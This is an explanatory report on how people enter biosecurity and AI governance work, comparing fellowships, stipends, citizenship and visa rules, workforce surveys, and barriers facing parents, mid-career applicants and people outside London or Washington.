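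Government posts can depend on citizenship. The National Academies' Biotechnology Regulatory Fellowship in Washington is open only to US citizens with an advanced degree and three to five years' experience, according to ASPPH's *Call for Applications NASEM Biotechnology Regulatory Fellowship Program*. It pays $70,000 for six months, or about $11,700 a month, compared with $7,000 a month at GovAI, but the Academies don't give fellows employee benefits.

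Some posts also require a security clearance. An employer has to sponsor it, so applicants can't get one in advance, and the investigation can take months. Someone who has left their job may have no income while they wait, even with an offer.

Arms-control diplomacy in biosecurity centres on the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Diplomats discuss it in Geneva, an expensive city for a young scientist from Kenya or Peru to visit. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) runs a fellowship that pays for the trip.

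The newest route, through fellowships on AI and biology, is much like entry into AI governance. ERA's fellowship lasts ten weeks and is open to anyone aged 18 or over. EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* (2026) gives the pay as £34,125 a year pro rata, which is about £6,560 for the ten weeks. Fellows also get housing, meals during working hours, travel and help with visas. Pivotal's new biodefence fellowship doesn't require a background in biology either, and accepts engineers, founders and operations staff as well as researchers.

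### Four programmes compared

Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship* is open to people with a graduate degree, current doctoral students, and people with at least three years' relevant experience. The UN's fellowship is for scientists under 35 from low- and middle-income countries that have joined the Biological Weapons Convention. UNODA's *Apply for the 2025 Youth for Biosecurity Fellowship* lists an advanced degree as a requirement but also encourages undergraduates with relevant experience to apply. Pivotal (2026) brings fellows to London for a supervised project. Brown University places mid-career professionals with organisations in Africa that work on biological threats (Pandemic Center, *Strengthening Biological Threat Reduction Capabilities Across Africa Fellowship Announcement*).

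| Programme | Pay | Time | Current job | References | Latest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | No stipend listed; travel, meals and lodging for three events | Part-time over ten months | Fellows can keep it | Two letters | 25 fellows (2026) |
| UN Youth for Biosecurity | No stipend listed; travel and stay in Geneva | Two to three hours a week online for a month, a group project, then five days in Geneva (2025) | Fellows can keep it, but must get permission to attend | None listed in the 2025 call | 21 fellows (2026) |
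| Pivotal biodefence | £6,000 to £8,000, plus travel, help with accommodation and weekday meals | Nine weeks in person | Most would need leave or have to resign | None listed in the announcement | At least 20 places planned (2026) |
| Brown | $30,000 | Up to half-time for a year | Fellows keep it | Written support from an employer or university | Seven fellows (2026) |

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asks for two letters of recommendation with the application, whereas GovAI asks for references only in the last round. The Center counts the letters among its main selection criteria, so a weak one could count against an applicant from the start. Applicants also send a 500-word statement, a 1,000-word essay, a CV and a short video.

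Eligibility can depend on citizenship, and the rules differ between programmes. Hopkins doesn't accept applicants from countries under US sanctions or embargoes, so an Iranian microbiologist would be ineligible there but could apply to the UN, which wouldn't accept an American.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security chose the 25 fellows in its 2026 class from more than 270 applicants (*Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity*, 2025), a selection rate of about 9%, compared with 5.7% in MATS's summer 2026 round. Judging by the affiliations in the announcement, ten fellows worked for governments or international bodies, seven for universities or a university-run laboratory, seven for think tanks and other non-profits, and one for a company.

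Only one fellow in that class, from Pakistan, is listed at an institution in a low- or middle-income country, though some who work for international bodies may be based in such countries. The fellowship used to be more American, with a typical class made up of 24 US citizens, two Britons and two Canadians, according to the University of Guelph's *John Hopkins Centre*. Johns Hopkins opened applications to nearly all countries for the 2022 class.

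The UN fellowship is much harder to get into. In 2025, UNODA chose 20 people from more than 2,400 applications (0.8%). Four of the eight jury members had been fellows the year before. In 2026, the UN chose 21 people from over 900 applications (about 2.3%), according to the EU's diplomatic service, which helps to fund the programme (EEAS, 2026). A free trip to Geneva and a small time commitment probably attract many people who couldn't consider nine weeks in London.

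Many of those chosen already have experience in the field. In 2025 the UN also ran a special round for women. The ten fellows in UNODA's *Young Women for Biosecurity Fellowship 2025* include the head of a government laboratory in Kazakhstan, a laboratory administrator in Tanzania and a Filipino research associate with 11 years' experience.

Some people also do more than one of these fellowships. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Meet the Biosecurity Game Changers Fellows* lists 15 people, at least four of whom had earlier been Hopkins or UN fellows. One is Edyth Parker, a genomic epidemiologist who joined Hopkins's 2023 class and then Brown's first cohort. At Brown she studied how people in Africa use DNA synthesis, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Safeguarding the Future* (2025). Four in 15 is about 27%, compared with the 12.4% of AI fellows in Clay's data who had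 done an earlier fellowship, but the difference could easily be chance.

### Who benefits from a part-time fellowship

A Hopkins fellow with a salaried job keeps the salary for all ten months and doesn't have to move. The main drawback is time away from work for two workshops and a symposium, which a health department or defence laboratory might count as training. A freelance researcher would lose income on those days. If the events took ten working days and she normally earned $200 a day, the free fellowship would cost her $2,000.

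The same arrangement does little for someone without a job, who would get contacts and a line on their CV but no money for rent. They might also find it harder to get two strong letters from supervisors. Hopkins doesn't require applicants to be employed, yet all 25 fellows in the 2026 class are listed with an employer or university. This doesn't prove that the selectors prefer people with posts, because it may be that few unemployed people apply.

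Brown explicitly requires a statement from each fellow's employer or university that the fellow can spend up to half their time on the placement. If the employer halves their salary, the $30,000 makes up the loss for anyone earning up to $60,000. If the employer keeps paying in full, the fellow is $30,000 better off. An unemployed person would gain most from the money but has no employer to sign the statement.

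The rules were looser in the 2024 pilot, which was also open to Americans. People between jobs could apply with a reference from a former employer, according to Brown University Pandemic Center's *Biosecurity Game Changers Fellowship* (2024). The stipend was $20,000 for 20 hours a week, and Brown advised fellows not to resign from their jobs. Tran found that American biosafety staff earned $127,351 on average in 2024. At that salary, a fellow whose employer halved their pay would have lost almost $44,000 over the year, even with the stipend.

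Brown's new programme also has a nine- or ten-week online course for up to 30 people, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Pandemic Center receives $900,000 grant for African biosecurity fellowship* (2026). Applicants need an employer's statement only if they also want the placement, so the course is easier to take for someone whose manager won't release them.

Full-time fellowships tend to favour different people. Pivotal's stipend appeals to a student with a free summer or someone who has just lost a job, but less to a hospital microbiologist who would have to resign for nine weeks' work. Pivotal can extend strong projects by up to two months, but a fellow who has no job when the fellowship ends faces the same unpaid search as Ruth.

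Contacts from a part-time fellowship can be useful for years. At least five of the 17 mentors Pivotal announced for 2026 appear in Hopkins's class lists. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a 2018 Hopkins fellow, is now a managing director at Coefficient Giving, which has funded the fellowship. These fellows might have done equally well without the programme, since Hopkins selects people who are already accomplished. But a newcomer who can't get into these networks will probably find it harder to meet the people who supervise projects and award grants.

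### Grants, past and present

Public money paid for some of the early training. The Hopkins centre, then called the UPMC Center for Health Security (2016), founded its fellowship in 2012 with support from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. In October 2016 it announced a three-year grant from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. That funder was still supporting the fellowship when Hopkins announced the 2026 class.

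Open Philanthropy also paid individuals directly. In 2018 it awarded five people a total of about $570,000 over three years, an average of $114,000 each, according to its *Early-Career Funding for Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*. Good Ventures, the foundation that finances much of Open Philanthropy's work, identified the recipients as two interns, two master's students and a doctoral student. The doctoral student, Cassidy Nelson, later became a Hopkins fellow and is one of Pivotal's 2026 mentors.

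The awards grew for a few years. Open Philanthropy gave about $1.4 million in 2019 and 2020, and about $2.1 million in another round. In January 2022 it made two awards together worth $3.4 million, recorded in Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Biosecurity Scholarships (2022)* and *Early-Career Funding for GCBRs*. The next two were much smaller, at about $352,000 in November 2022 and $520,000 in January 2023. The seven awards total roughly $8.4 million, assuming no money is counted twice.

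Coefficient Giving's biosecurity scholarships covered graduate students' tuition and gave them a stipend for living costs and travel. Applicants could also request money for an internship, a summer in a laboratory or an independent project. This was generous support for the long training that biosecurity often requires, but it was only for a small group. *Biosecurity Scholarships* describes the intended applicants as people interested chiefly in catastrophic biological risks and their effect on the very long-run future. Someone concerned mainly with near-term outbreaks would have been a poor fit, even if they needed the money.

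The scholarships have closed, and applicants now use Coefficient Giving's general transition grants, which can still pay for a degree. One sample applicant is a computational biologist who wants four months to learn about DNA synthesis screening (checking orders for synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences). Combining the programmes makes it harder to see how much money goes to biosecurity entrants, because the programme's page doesn't give a separate figure for them.

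More money is available to organisations. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team expected to direct over $100 million in 2026, according to its *Request for Proposals*, which closed in May. The call covered fellowships and training as well as protective equipment, AI safeguards and policy work. At the 2018 average, 1% of the $100 million would support almost nine individual entrants.

### Federal cuts since 2025

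The US government is a major employer in biosecurity, so cuts to its workforce could eliminate entry-level jobs as well as training posts. In February 2025, President Trump ordered the end of the Presidential Management Fellows programme, a two-year route into federal jobs for people with advanced degrees. A month later, the Department of Health and Human Services announced plans to cut its full-time staff from 82,000 to 62,000. The department includes the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and BARDA, which funds vaccines and drugs for biological emergencies.

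Those figures don't show how many of the lost jobs were in biosecurity, or how many a beginner could have taken. Hopkins's class lists are only a rough check. Federal employees, including those in Congress and on federal commissions, made up five of 30 fellows in the 2024 class, six of 31 in 2025 and five of 25 in 2026. Their share didn't fall, but these fellows already had jobs, and Hopkins chose the 2026 class less than a year after the department announced its plans.

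Some training posts survived. The Biotechnology Regulatory Fellowship took applications in 2026 for the following year. BARDA also advertised a full-time fellowship that people can do remotely. The initial term is one year, and renewal depends on BARDA's recommendation and available funds, so a new graduate can't count on a second year.

Beginners may also face more competition, because experienced federal staff who lose their jobs will apply to the same think tanks and companies, and some will already have a security clearance. This is an inference from the size of the cuts, and testing it would require data on applicants or new hires.

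### What surveys show about the workforce

Tran's study is the best source on pay and demographics, though it covers a different workforce from that of think tanks and fellowships. It uses 2,437 responses to five surveys between 2013 and 2024. The surveys covered affiliates of ABSA International (a biosafety association) and contacts for the committees that oversee biological research at American institutions. The table gives percentages of those who answered each question.

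| Characteristic | 2013 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 56% | 48% |
| Under 40 | 27% | 17% |
| More than 15 years' experience | 33% | 43% |
| Doctorate | 27% | 50% |
| Employed by a university | 55% | 57% |
| Employed by government | 11% | 17% |

The fall in the share of women is small enough to be due to chance. The increases in age and qualifications are too large for that, although they could partly reflect who was on the contact lists. In 2024, 88% of respondents were White, much the same as in 2016. Average pay rose from $88,008 in 2013 to $127,351 in 2024, but did not clearly change after adjusting for inflation.

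The ageing could mean that employers hire fewer beginners or that experienced staff stay longer. The difference matters for entrants, but the survey can't show which explanation is right because it doesn't follow individuals. Only about 14% of respondents in 2024 had less than five years' experience. People new to a laboratory may be less likely to join a professional association or serve as a committee's contact, so the survey may undercount them.

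People could skip questions, and only 244 of the 520 respondents in 2024 gave their gender. The survey also provides little evidence about biosecurity in the narrower sense of preventing deliberate misuse, because only 17 of the 295 people who described how they divided their time between biosafety and biosecurity in 2024 spent most of it on biosecurity. Tran reports the level of people's degrees but not the subject, and everyone in the sample worked in the United States.

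Evidence from other countries is thinner. The International Federation of Biosafety Associations tested a diversity survey with its Nigerian member in late 2020 and then opened it to professionals worldwide (*Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion in Global Biosafety and Biosecurity*). Its 2021 recommendations identify gender and age as areas needing particular attention but give no workforce figures. UNODA's *Apply for the Young Women for Biosecurity Fellowship 2025* describes women as underrepresented in discussions of biosafety and biosecurity. This is consistent with Tran's figures, because a profession can employ nearly as many women as men in its laboratories and still send mostly men to discussions in Geneva.

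### Where AI governance has data and biosecurity has none

The four biosecurity programmes publish names, and some publish the number of applicants. They don't appear to publish anything like MATS's analyses of who succeeds, though those analyses are an imperfect guide to AI governance.

| Question | AI safety and governance | Biosecurity programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Do applicants with referees from the field do better? | Yes, among 2,203 MATS applicants | No figures |
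| Do women and men succeed at similar rates? | Yes, across four MATS rounds | No figures |
| Do repeat applicants do better? | Yes, at MATS | No figures |
| How many fellows do another fellowship? | Clay's data on 647 people | Only what the published names show |
| Are fellows from richer families? | No figures | No figures |

Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. Hopkins lists more than 200 fellows since 2017 with their employers at the time, so a researcher could look up their current jobs, as Clay did for AI fellows. Hopkins would have to use its own application records to learn about the people it rejected.

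## What stops mid-career people and people outside the main hubs?

Biosecurity fellows at Hopkins and Brown can keep their jobs, but most AI governance fellowships involve spending about three months in London or Washington. That is easier for a student with a free summer than for a 42-year-old with a child and a mortgage, and harder still for someone who needs a visa. Nobody has counted how many people give up for these reasons. The evidence is testimony from people trying to enter the field, a few comments from people who hire, and, most reliably, the published rules of employers and fellowships, which anyone can check.

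### Experienced applicants and cautious employers

The most detailed testimony comes from the 2026 interviews with 18 experienced professionals and seven people on the hiring side. The two interviewers were trying to move into AI safety themselves, at their own expense. They found most of the professionals through their earlier article, in which they argued that the field lacked routes in for generalists, so people who had got in easily had little reason to respond. They also didn't separate those who had succeeded from those still trying, so the interviews can't give a success rate.

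Thirteen interviewees called moving into the field the most complicated career change they had ever attempted. One applicant went through an eight-month hiring process with eight stages, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. The applicant said that a more senior job in another industry would have demanded less. Another spent weeks on forms and tests, then met a final interviewer who wasn't familiar with what they had submitted. Some work tests took several days in person, which is difficult for anyone who needs a visa or has used up their leave.

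Employers have reasons to be careful. One organisation received 670 applications for one special projects role. Estimates of the time spent on each applicant ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes, so a first look at all 670 would take about six to 56 hours. One recruiter met applicants who couldn't talk about the experience on their CVs. Another organisation found that people with impressive careers in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. An employer that rejects an experienced applicant hasn't necessarily misjudged them.

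Someone who has 30 seconds to read each CV will probably look for names they recognise. This may be why hiring staff ask about events, courses and vocabulary that people pick up inside the community. Three organisations admitted that they struggle to judge credentials from outside it, and nine applicants didn't know which signals mattered. One of the nine, who had ten years' experience in product work, was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what would count. A public health worker with over 20 years' experience, commenting on the interviews, had heard from several people that former government staff are too rigid for AI work.

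BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that small organisations can't match the salaries at big technology companies, so they look for people who care about AI risk and can explain why. BlueDot thinks the biggest barrier for capable newcomers is a lack of knowledge about the field and its problems. It has an interest in this diagnosis because it recommends its own free 30-hour course as the way to start.

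People disagree about how long it takes to acquire context. Several people involved in hiring told the same interviewers, in an earlier round, that a competent senior professional needs only weeks. One described a hire with no AI safety experience who soon made a large difference to the organisation. A commenter who used to run an AI safety group doubted that this could happen without a lot of individual mentoring. If weeks are enough, an employer who screens for conference attendance is rejecting people over something they could learn in their first month, though such caution makes more sense if it takes years. The answer probably depends on the job, since an accountant needs less context than someone deciding which research to fund.

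### Six months of volunteering

Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, describes her attempt to move into AI safety in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026). In the six months after she decided to switch in late 2025, she volunteered for two AI safety groups, redesigning one's events page and rebuilding the other's whole website. She also took careers advice, completed a short BlueDot course and attended a conference in London. Commercial projects paid her bills, but she treated them "like a side project". By June 2026 she had promising leads but no paid contract.

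Marais doesn't say how many hours she volunteered or how much income she lost. If she gave up ten hours a week of paid work at £40 an hour, she lost £10,400 over the six months, nearly as much as GovAI pays its London fellows. She thinks freelancing prepared her to work without a clear path, and that many others would stop sooner.

In a reply, Karen Maria Alston, another generalist trying to enter the field, asks whether the system selects people who can afford long periods of uncertainty rather than those who could contribute most. Alston's mentor is leaving the field because she has to support her family. Marais answers that some selection of this kind may be appropriate because the field depends on a fairly small group of donors. A commenter on *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* also defends the difficulty of getting in as a test of commitment, but concedes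 that family duties would stop even some committed people.

That concession weakens the defence considerably. Unpaid work is a fair test of commitment only if it requires about the same sacrifice from everyone. Someone whose partner pays the rent can volunteer for six months out of mild interest, while a single parent who cares far more may not manage one month. An employer can't tell from the finished website which of them made the greater sacrifice.

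Other replies suggest a simpler explanation, that the field has more applicants than jobs. One commenter points out that if employers were desperate for generalists, nobody would need to work unpaid for months to get hired. Cathy Bogaart, who has over 20 years' experience in communications and has worked for AI safety organisations, was also told that the field needed her skills, but she has seen no sign of a shortage. She suspects the need has been miscommunicated and says the field may simply be well staffed. In a crowded field, many good applicants would fail even if contacts made no difference, but people who could afford to keep applying would still have an advantage.

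Ben West, who hires generalists, explains in the same discussion why referrals are attractive. He says that advertising for people who have done the same job before excludes others who could do it, while advertising for anyone who can do it mostly tests applicants' self-confidence. People he knows well can judge candidates by his standards, but he admits that relying on them "means I don't hire from outside my circle". This is one manager's account, and it doesn't show how many jobs go to people with referrals.

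West also wrote that "senior" in a job title deters talented young people and attracts untalented old ones. Another commenter saw a hint of ageism in this and said that many people at a BlueDot session for generalists believed they had experienced it. West replied that he was not reluctant to hire older people, had more than 20 years' experience himself, and only wanted a word for skill that didn't also mean age. Nobody in the exchange gave figures. One person on the hiring side told the interviewers that AI safety staff were much younger than colleagues in any other sector where that person had worked. Age discrimination could explain this, but so could the field being young and recruiting heavily from universities.

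Some programmes seek older entrants. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), the Horizon Fellowship has added a senior level for people who typically have at least 12 years' full-time experience, including leadership. These fellows will normally get placements with more responsibility, and they don't need a background in policy. GovAI has advertised for a programme manager whose first-year projects might include a pilot programme for senior visitors.

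### Where the jobs are, and who may take them

Much AI governance work takes place near the governments and companies it tries to influence, in London, Washington, Brussels and the San Francisco Bay Area. The Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University in South Africa notes that AI safety research is also concentrated in a few American and European institutions. The new residency for generalists lasts three months and takes place in Berkeley, according to Luma's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*. When one of the residency's organisers mentioned it to Marais, she said she would love to see opportunities that didn't involve moving for months.

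Visa and citizenship rules can exclude people who are willing to move. GovAI's Washington fellowship accepts only people who already have the right to work in the United States. Horizon's fellows have to live in the Washington area throughout their placement, and Horizon can't sponsor visas. Permanent residents can apply, but they may be ineligible for some placements because they aren't citizens, according to a commenter on *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*.

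Online programmes don't always solve this. Horizon's Career Accelerator is virtual, runs from September to May and has no minimum requirements for education or experience. But it generally expects applicants to have permission to work in the US, although it will consider exceptional people from abroad, according to La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). Ruth could therefore take part from Columbus, while a lawyer in Nairobi probably couldn't.

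Britain is more open, especially to engineers. The UK's AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Candidates for non-technical roles must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship or permanent residence. A Kenyan lawyer therefore meets the nationality rules for a policy post, but a Colombian lawyer who has never lived in Britain probably can't apply for one. Some posts also require security vetting, which usually means at least two years of recent residence in the UK, or ten for the highest level.

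Contacts are also harder to make from a distance. *On-ramps for mid-career non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety* is a first-person account by someone who spent 15 years as an editor in Russian-language media and now lives in the US. The former editor argues that a conference livestream includes the talks but not the corridor conversations, where someone might suggest a project or make an introduction. Attending in person requires airfare, perhaps a visa, and days away from paid work.

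Language is a less obvious barrier. The former editor speaks English at work but didn't grow up arguing in it. AI safety circles expect writers to state their assumptions and say how confident they are in each claim. Someone from a tradition that shows authority by synthesising a subject may seem a weaker thinker only because they write in a different style. This is plausible, but testing it would require giving reviewers the same argument written in both styles.

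In this account, the barriers reinforce one another, so removing one may not help. Applicants can partly make up for an unfamiliar CV by producing good work, but they can't create a network or an income by themselves. Podar, in *Heramb Podar's Quick takes*, thinks promising people in low- and middle-income countries are more likely to drop out, partly because they can't meet useful contacts at a local meetup, as people in New York or Oxford can. Someone replied that career guides mostly suit people who can risk months of unemployment. Neither offers data on who drops out.

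### A parent asked to spend three months in London

Lucía, an invented example, is 42 and works for the telecoms regulator in Bogotá. She has a working partner and a four-year-old son. GovAI offers her a place in London from 18 January to 9 April 2027. It will sponsor her visa, help with her own travel and provide weekday lunches, but the published terms don't mention help for families.

The table compares Lucía's finances with those of a 24-year-old graduate who can give up her rented room before she leaves. The £12,000 stipend is GovAI's actual figure, but all the costs are assumptions.

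| Over three months | Graduate without children | Lucía goes alone | Lucía brings her son |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend | £12,000 | £12,000 | £12,000 |
| Rent in London | £3,000 | £3,000 | £6,600 |
| Other living costs in London | £1,500 | £1,500 | £2,100 |
| Extra childcare | £0 | £900 | £4,500 |
| Her share of bills in Bogotá | £0 | £2,100 | £2,100 |
| Her son's flights | £0 | £0 | £800 |
| Left before tax | £7,500 | £4,500 | −£4,100 |

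If Lucía earns £2,000 a month in Bogotá, she would normally have £3,900 left after three months of the same bills. Going to London alone would leave her £600 better off than that, before tax, but she would spend 12 weeks away from her four-year-old, which her partner would have to agree to and many parents would refuse. Bringing the child would leave her £4,100 short, which is £8,000 worse than staying at home. A single parent with nobody to leave a child with would have only this more expensive option.

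Her age matters because she already has a career and a salary to lose, which the graduate may not. If the regulator gives her unpaid leave, she can try the fellowship and return to her job afterwards. If she has to resign, she loses £2,000 a month from the day the fellowship ends.

Nationality makes the period after the fellowship harder. Lucía's visa covers only the three months of the fellowship, so she will probably have to look for work from Bogotá. She has £4,500 and spends £900 a month, so her money will last five months. On the earlier assumption of one successful application a year, she has a 34% chance of finding a job in that time. If visa and citizenship rules exclude her from half of the suitable posts, her chance falls to 19%, while a Londoner with the same skills and five months' money would still have a 34% chance. If Lucía did get a job in London, her partner would have to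 leave his own job or take care of their son without her.

Lucía can't easily avoid moving. GovAI's part-time places are for people already working in Washington, and she would have to apply for a place in London without knowing whether she qualifies for GovAI's adjustments for senior candidates.

### A fellowship in Cape Town

Another approach is to hold fellowships in cheaper places that more people can enter. CAIRF, a fellowship on how AI systems can work with one another and help people cooperate, ran its first round in Cape Town from January to April 2026. It paid fellows $3,000 a month, helped with travel, and provided workday meals and free private accommodation, so fellows didn't need savings for a deposit. The University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) invited people at any career stage to apply and promised flights from anywhere in the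 world.

The organisers of the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship wanted to give African researchers a way into AI safety and offer an alternative to people facing strict visa rules elsewhere. In their appeal for donations, Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, they estimated the cost at about $20,500 per fellow. Stipends made up 46% of this and accommodation 10%, or about $680 a month per fellow. At the time, the organisers had money for six fellows and hoped to fund 12 to 15.

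The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a fellowship whose ten participants came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. Their mentors included researchers at Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto. Some fellows built a tool to test whether AI agents can represent people's views in a debate, and another designed a test of when agents should share private information.

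The programme accepted only about one in 100 applicants, a much lower rate than at MATS. Moving the fellowship to Cape Town made it easier to take up a place, but very few places were available. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes the fellowship as a way to develop junior researchers, so it is weak evidence of what would help someone like Lucía. Three months in Cape Town would also separate her from her son, unless she could bring him.

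A second programme, for about 20 researchers, runs in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. It is open to all nationalities and offers the same stipend, accommodation, a return flight and visa support letters, according to *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship*. It is aimed mainly at people who have a doctorate or are working towards one. The announcement of the first programme's results doesn't list the jobs its fellows found. The organisers see growing demand for AI safety researchers at South African universities, but fellows who want to work in London or Washington will still need permission to work there.

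## Does the way in narrow the field's range of views?

Savings, contacts and passports affect who can take up a place in AI governance. Some critics believe that the people who get in also think alike. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues report in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) that scholars have blamed AI safety's ties to effective altruism for making its ideology uniform and leaving out other voices.

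This criticism combines the claims that programmes choose people with certain views, that people's backgrounds shape their views, and that their views affect the research and policy they produce. A programme that selected for opinions could narrow the field's range of views even if its fellows came from many different backgrounds. But a shortage of women or of people who grew up poor would narrow that range only if background affects what people think or notice.

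### How MATS scored applicants' views

In its summer 2026 round, MATS asked applicants to rank a set of AI risks and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking. According to its analysis, MATS cares whether people are working on AI safety "for the right reasons", and this was one way it tried to find out. The table divides applicants into fifths by score.

| Fifth of applicants | Average score | Invited to a work test | Ranked by a mentor |
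|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40.5 | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| Second | 57.9 | 18.5% | 5.3% |
| Middle | 69.7 | 26.1% | 8.4% |
| Fourth | 81.2 | 26.9% | 10.5% |
| Highest | 94.8 | 30.7% | 15.1% |

Mentors ranked about 64 people from the highest-scoring fifth of applicants and 17 from the lowest. If they had ranked the same share of every fifth, they would have ranked about 21 more people from the lowest. The average score was clearly higher among the people mentors ranked (about 77) than among all applicants (about 69). Mentors still ranked some people with unusual answers, as about 40 of the 188 ranked people with a score came from the two lowest fifths.

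The score may measure knowledge as well as agreement. Someone who has read about AI safety for two years knows roughly how people in the field order the risks, and can reproduce that order without believing it. Suppose the reference ordering puts losing control of AI above losing jobs to it. A labour economist who puts jobs first may have studied the arguments about control and rejected them, or may never have come across them. The economist gets the same low score either way, but would bring informed disagreement to the field only in the first case.

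People in the highest fifth were about twice as likely as those in the lowest to be invited to a work test, but four times as likely to end up on a mentor's list. The figures are consistent both with the highest fifth knowing more and doing better in tests and interviews, and with mentors preferring people who agreed with them.

MATS's numbers give little support for its claim that most of the score's effect came from the stages before mentors saw the applications. The score predicts ranking with an AUC of 0.65 among all applicants and 0.61 among empirical applicants at the mentor stage, a difference small enough to be chance. Using everything MATS knew about those empirical applicants' referees gives an AUC of 0.63, which is close to the score's 0.61.

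MATS could separate knowledge of the field from agreement with it by asking applicants for two orderings, their own and the one they think most AI safety researchers would give. An applicant who gets the researchers' ordering right but gives a different one of their own knows the field and disagrees with it. MATS could also check whether fellows with low scores do worse research. The analysis recommends keeping the question as "a cheap and effective screen", and it mentions an internal memo in favour of filtering more aggressively for commitment to the mission.

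A safety programme has good reason to care about motives, because the people it trains could use their skills to build more dangerous systems. But the ranking question could also count against people who are committed to safety and have different priorities. The hiring staff who asked about events and vocabulary in the 2026 interviews ran a similar risk.

### Who pays for safety research

Funders can also narrow a field's range of views, even if every fellowship selects only for skill. Between 2019 and mid-2026, three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 2,328 papers that a language model classified as AI safety from their titles and abstracts. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of them. The next most common philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, appear in ten and eight.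 A researcher who needs a grant and disagrees with the largest funder therefore has few comparable places to apply.

But those 120 papers are only about 5% of the total, and most recent safety papers have no visible connection to the field's own organisations or funders. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had such a connection, compared with 150 of the 954 papers with available text in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. Papers without a visible connection therefore made up about 85% of the growth between those years. Many of their authors are probably university and company researchers who took up the subject without doing a fellowship. If so, the fellowships have less and less control over the range of views in technical research.

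The figures are rough. The search for connections used a fixed list of organisations and probably missed about a tenth of the affiliations. The classification is also broad, as it includes 657 papers on interpretability (the study of how AI systems work internally) and 298 on making systems resist attacks. People can work on either for commercial reasons without any interest in catastrophic risks.

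These papers also provide almost no evidence about AI governance or biosecurity, because only 26 of them are about policy and governance and three are about biological risk. Governance researchers often write reports and memos instead of conference papers. These researchers may depend more on a few funders, since a machine learning department has less reason to pay for a memo on export rules than for a paper on interpretability. That is a guess, which could be tested by counting the funders of think tanks' publications in a similar way.

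### Do people from different backgrounds worry about different things?

The largest relevant survey is of AI researchers in general. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. They had invited almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers, and 7.6% responded. They asked respondents to write, in an open text box, the one thing about AI that worried them most.

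The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe), and 4.0% named the problem of aligning or controlling AI.

Women were twice as likely as men to mention bias in AI systems (8% compared with 4%). At those rates, about 5% of people would mention bias in a field where four in five are men, and 6% would in a field with equal numbers of women and men. Women also agreed more strongly that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, although nearly everyone agreed to some extent. Changing the gender balance alone would therefore alter the mix of worries only slightly.

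Views also differed somewhat by type of employer. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to worry about hype (7% compared with 4%), and almost none mentioned the environment, compared with 2% of university researchers.

The gaps were wider between people who did and didn't think artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, though the survey left the term undefined. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype, compared with 1% and 10% among those who didn't. A fellowship that selected people for their expectations about AGI would therefore probably change the mix of worries more than one that selected for gender. But a belief about AGI is itself a view, so this gap doesn't show that people's backgrounds affect their views.

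O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3.4% as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative, long-term dangers. But the question allowed only one main worry, so someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction could still name misinformation because it is already happening. In an earlier survey by the research group AI Impacts, roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. The public may be more worried still. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Whether concern about extinction is a narrow view depends on whom the field is compared with and how the question is worded.

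The low response rate probably makes O'Donovan's sample unrepresentative, and AI has advanced a great deal since mid-2024. The paper reports no large differences between researchers in the UK and those elsewhere. It doesn't compare people from richer and poorer families, so it can't test the part of the criticism about money.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a smaller survey that compares people by occupation. Severin Field, then a fellow at ERA, questioned 111 people with experience or postgraduate training in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

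| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

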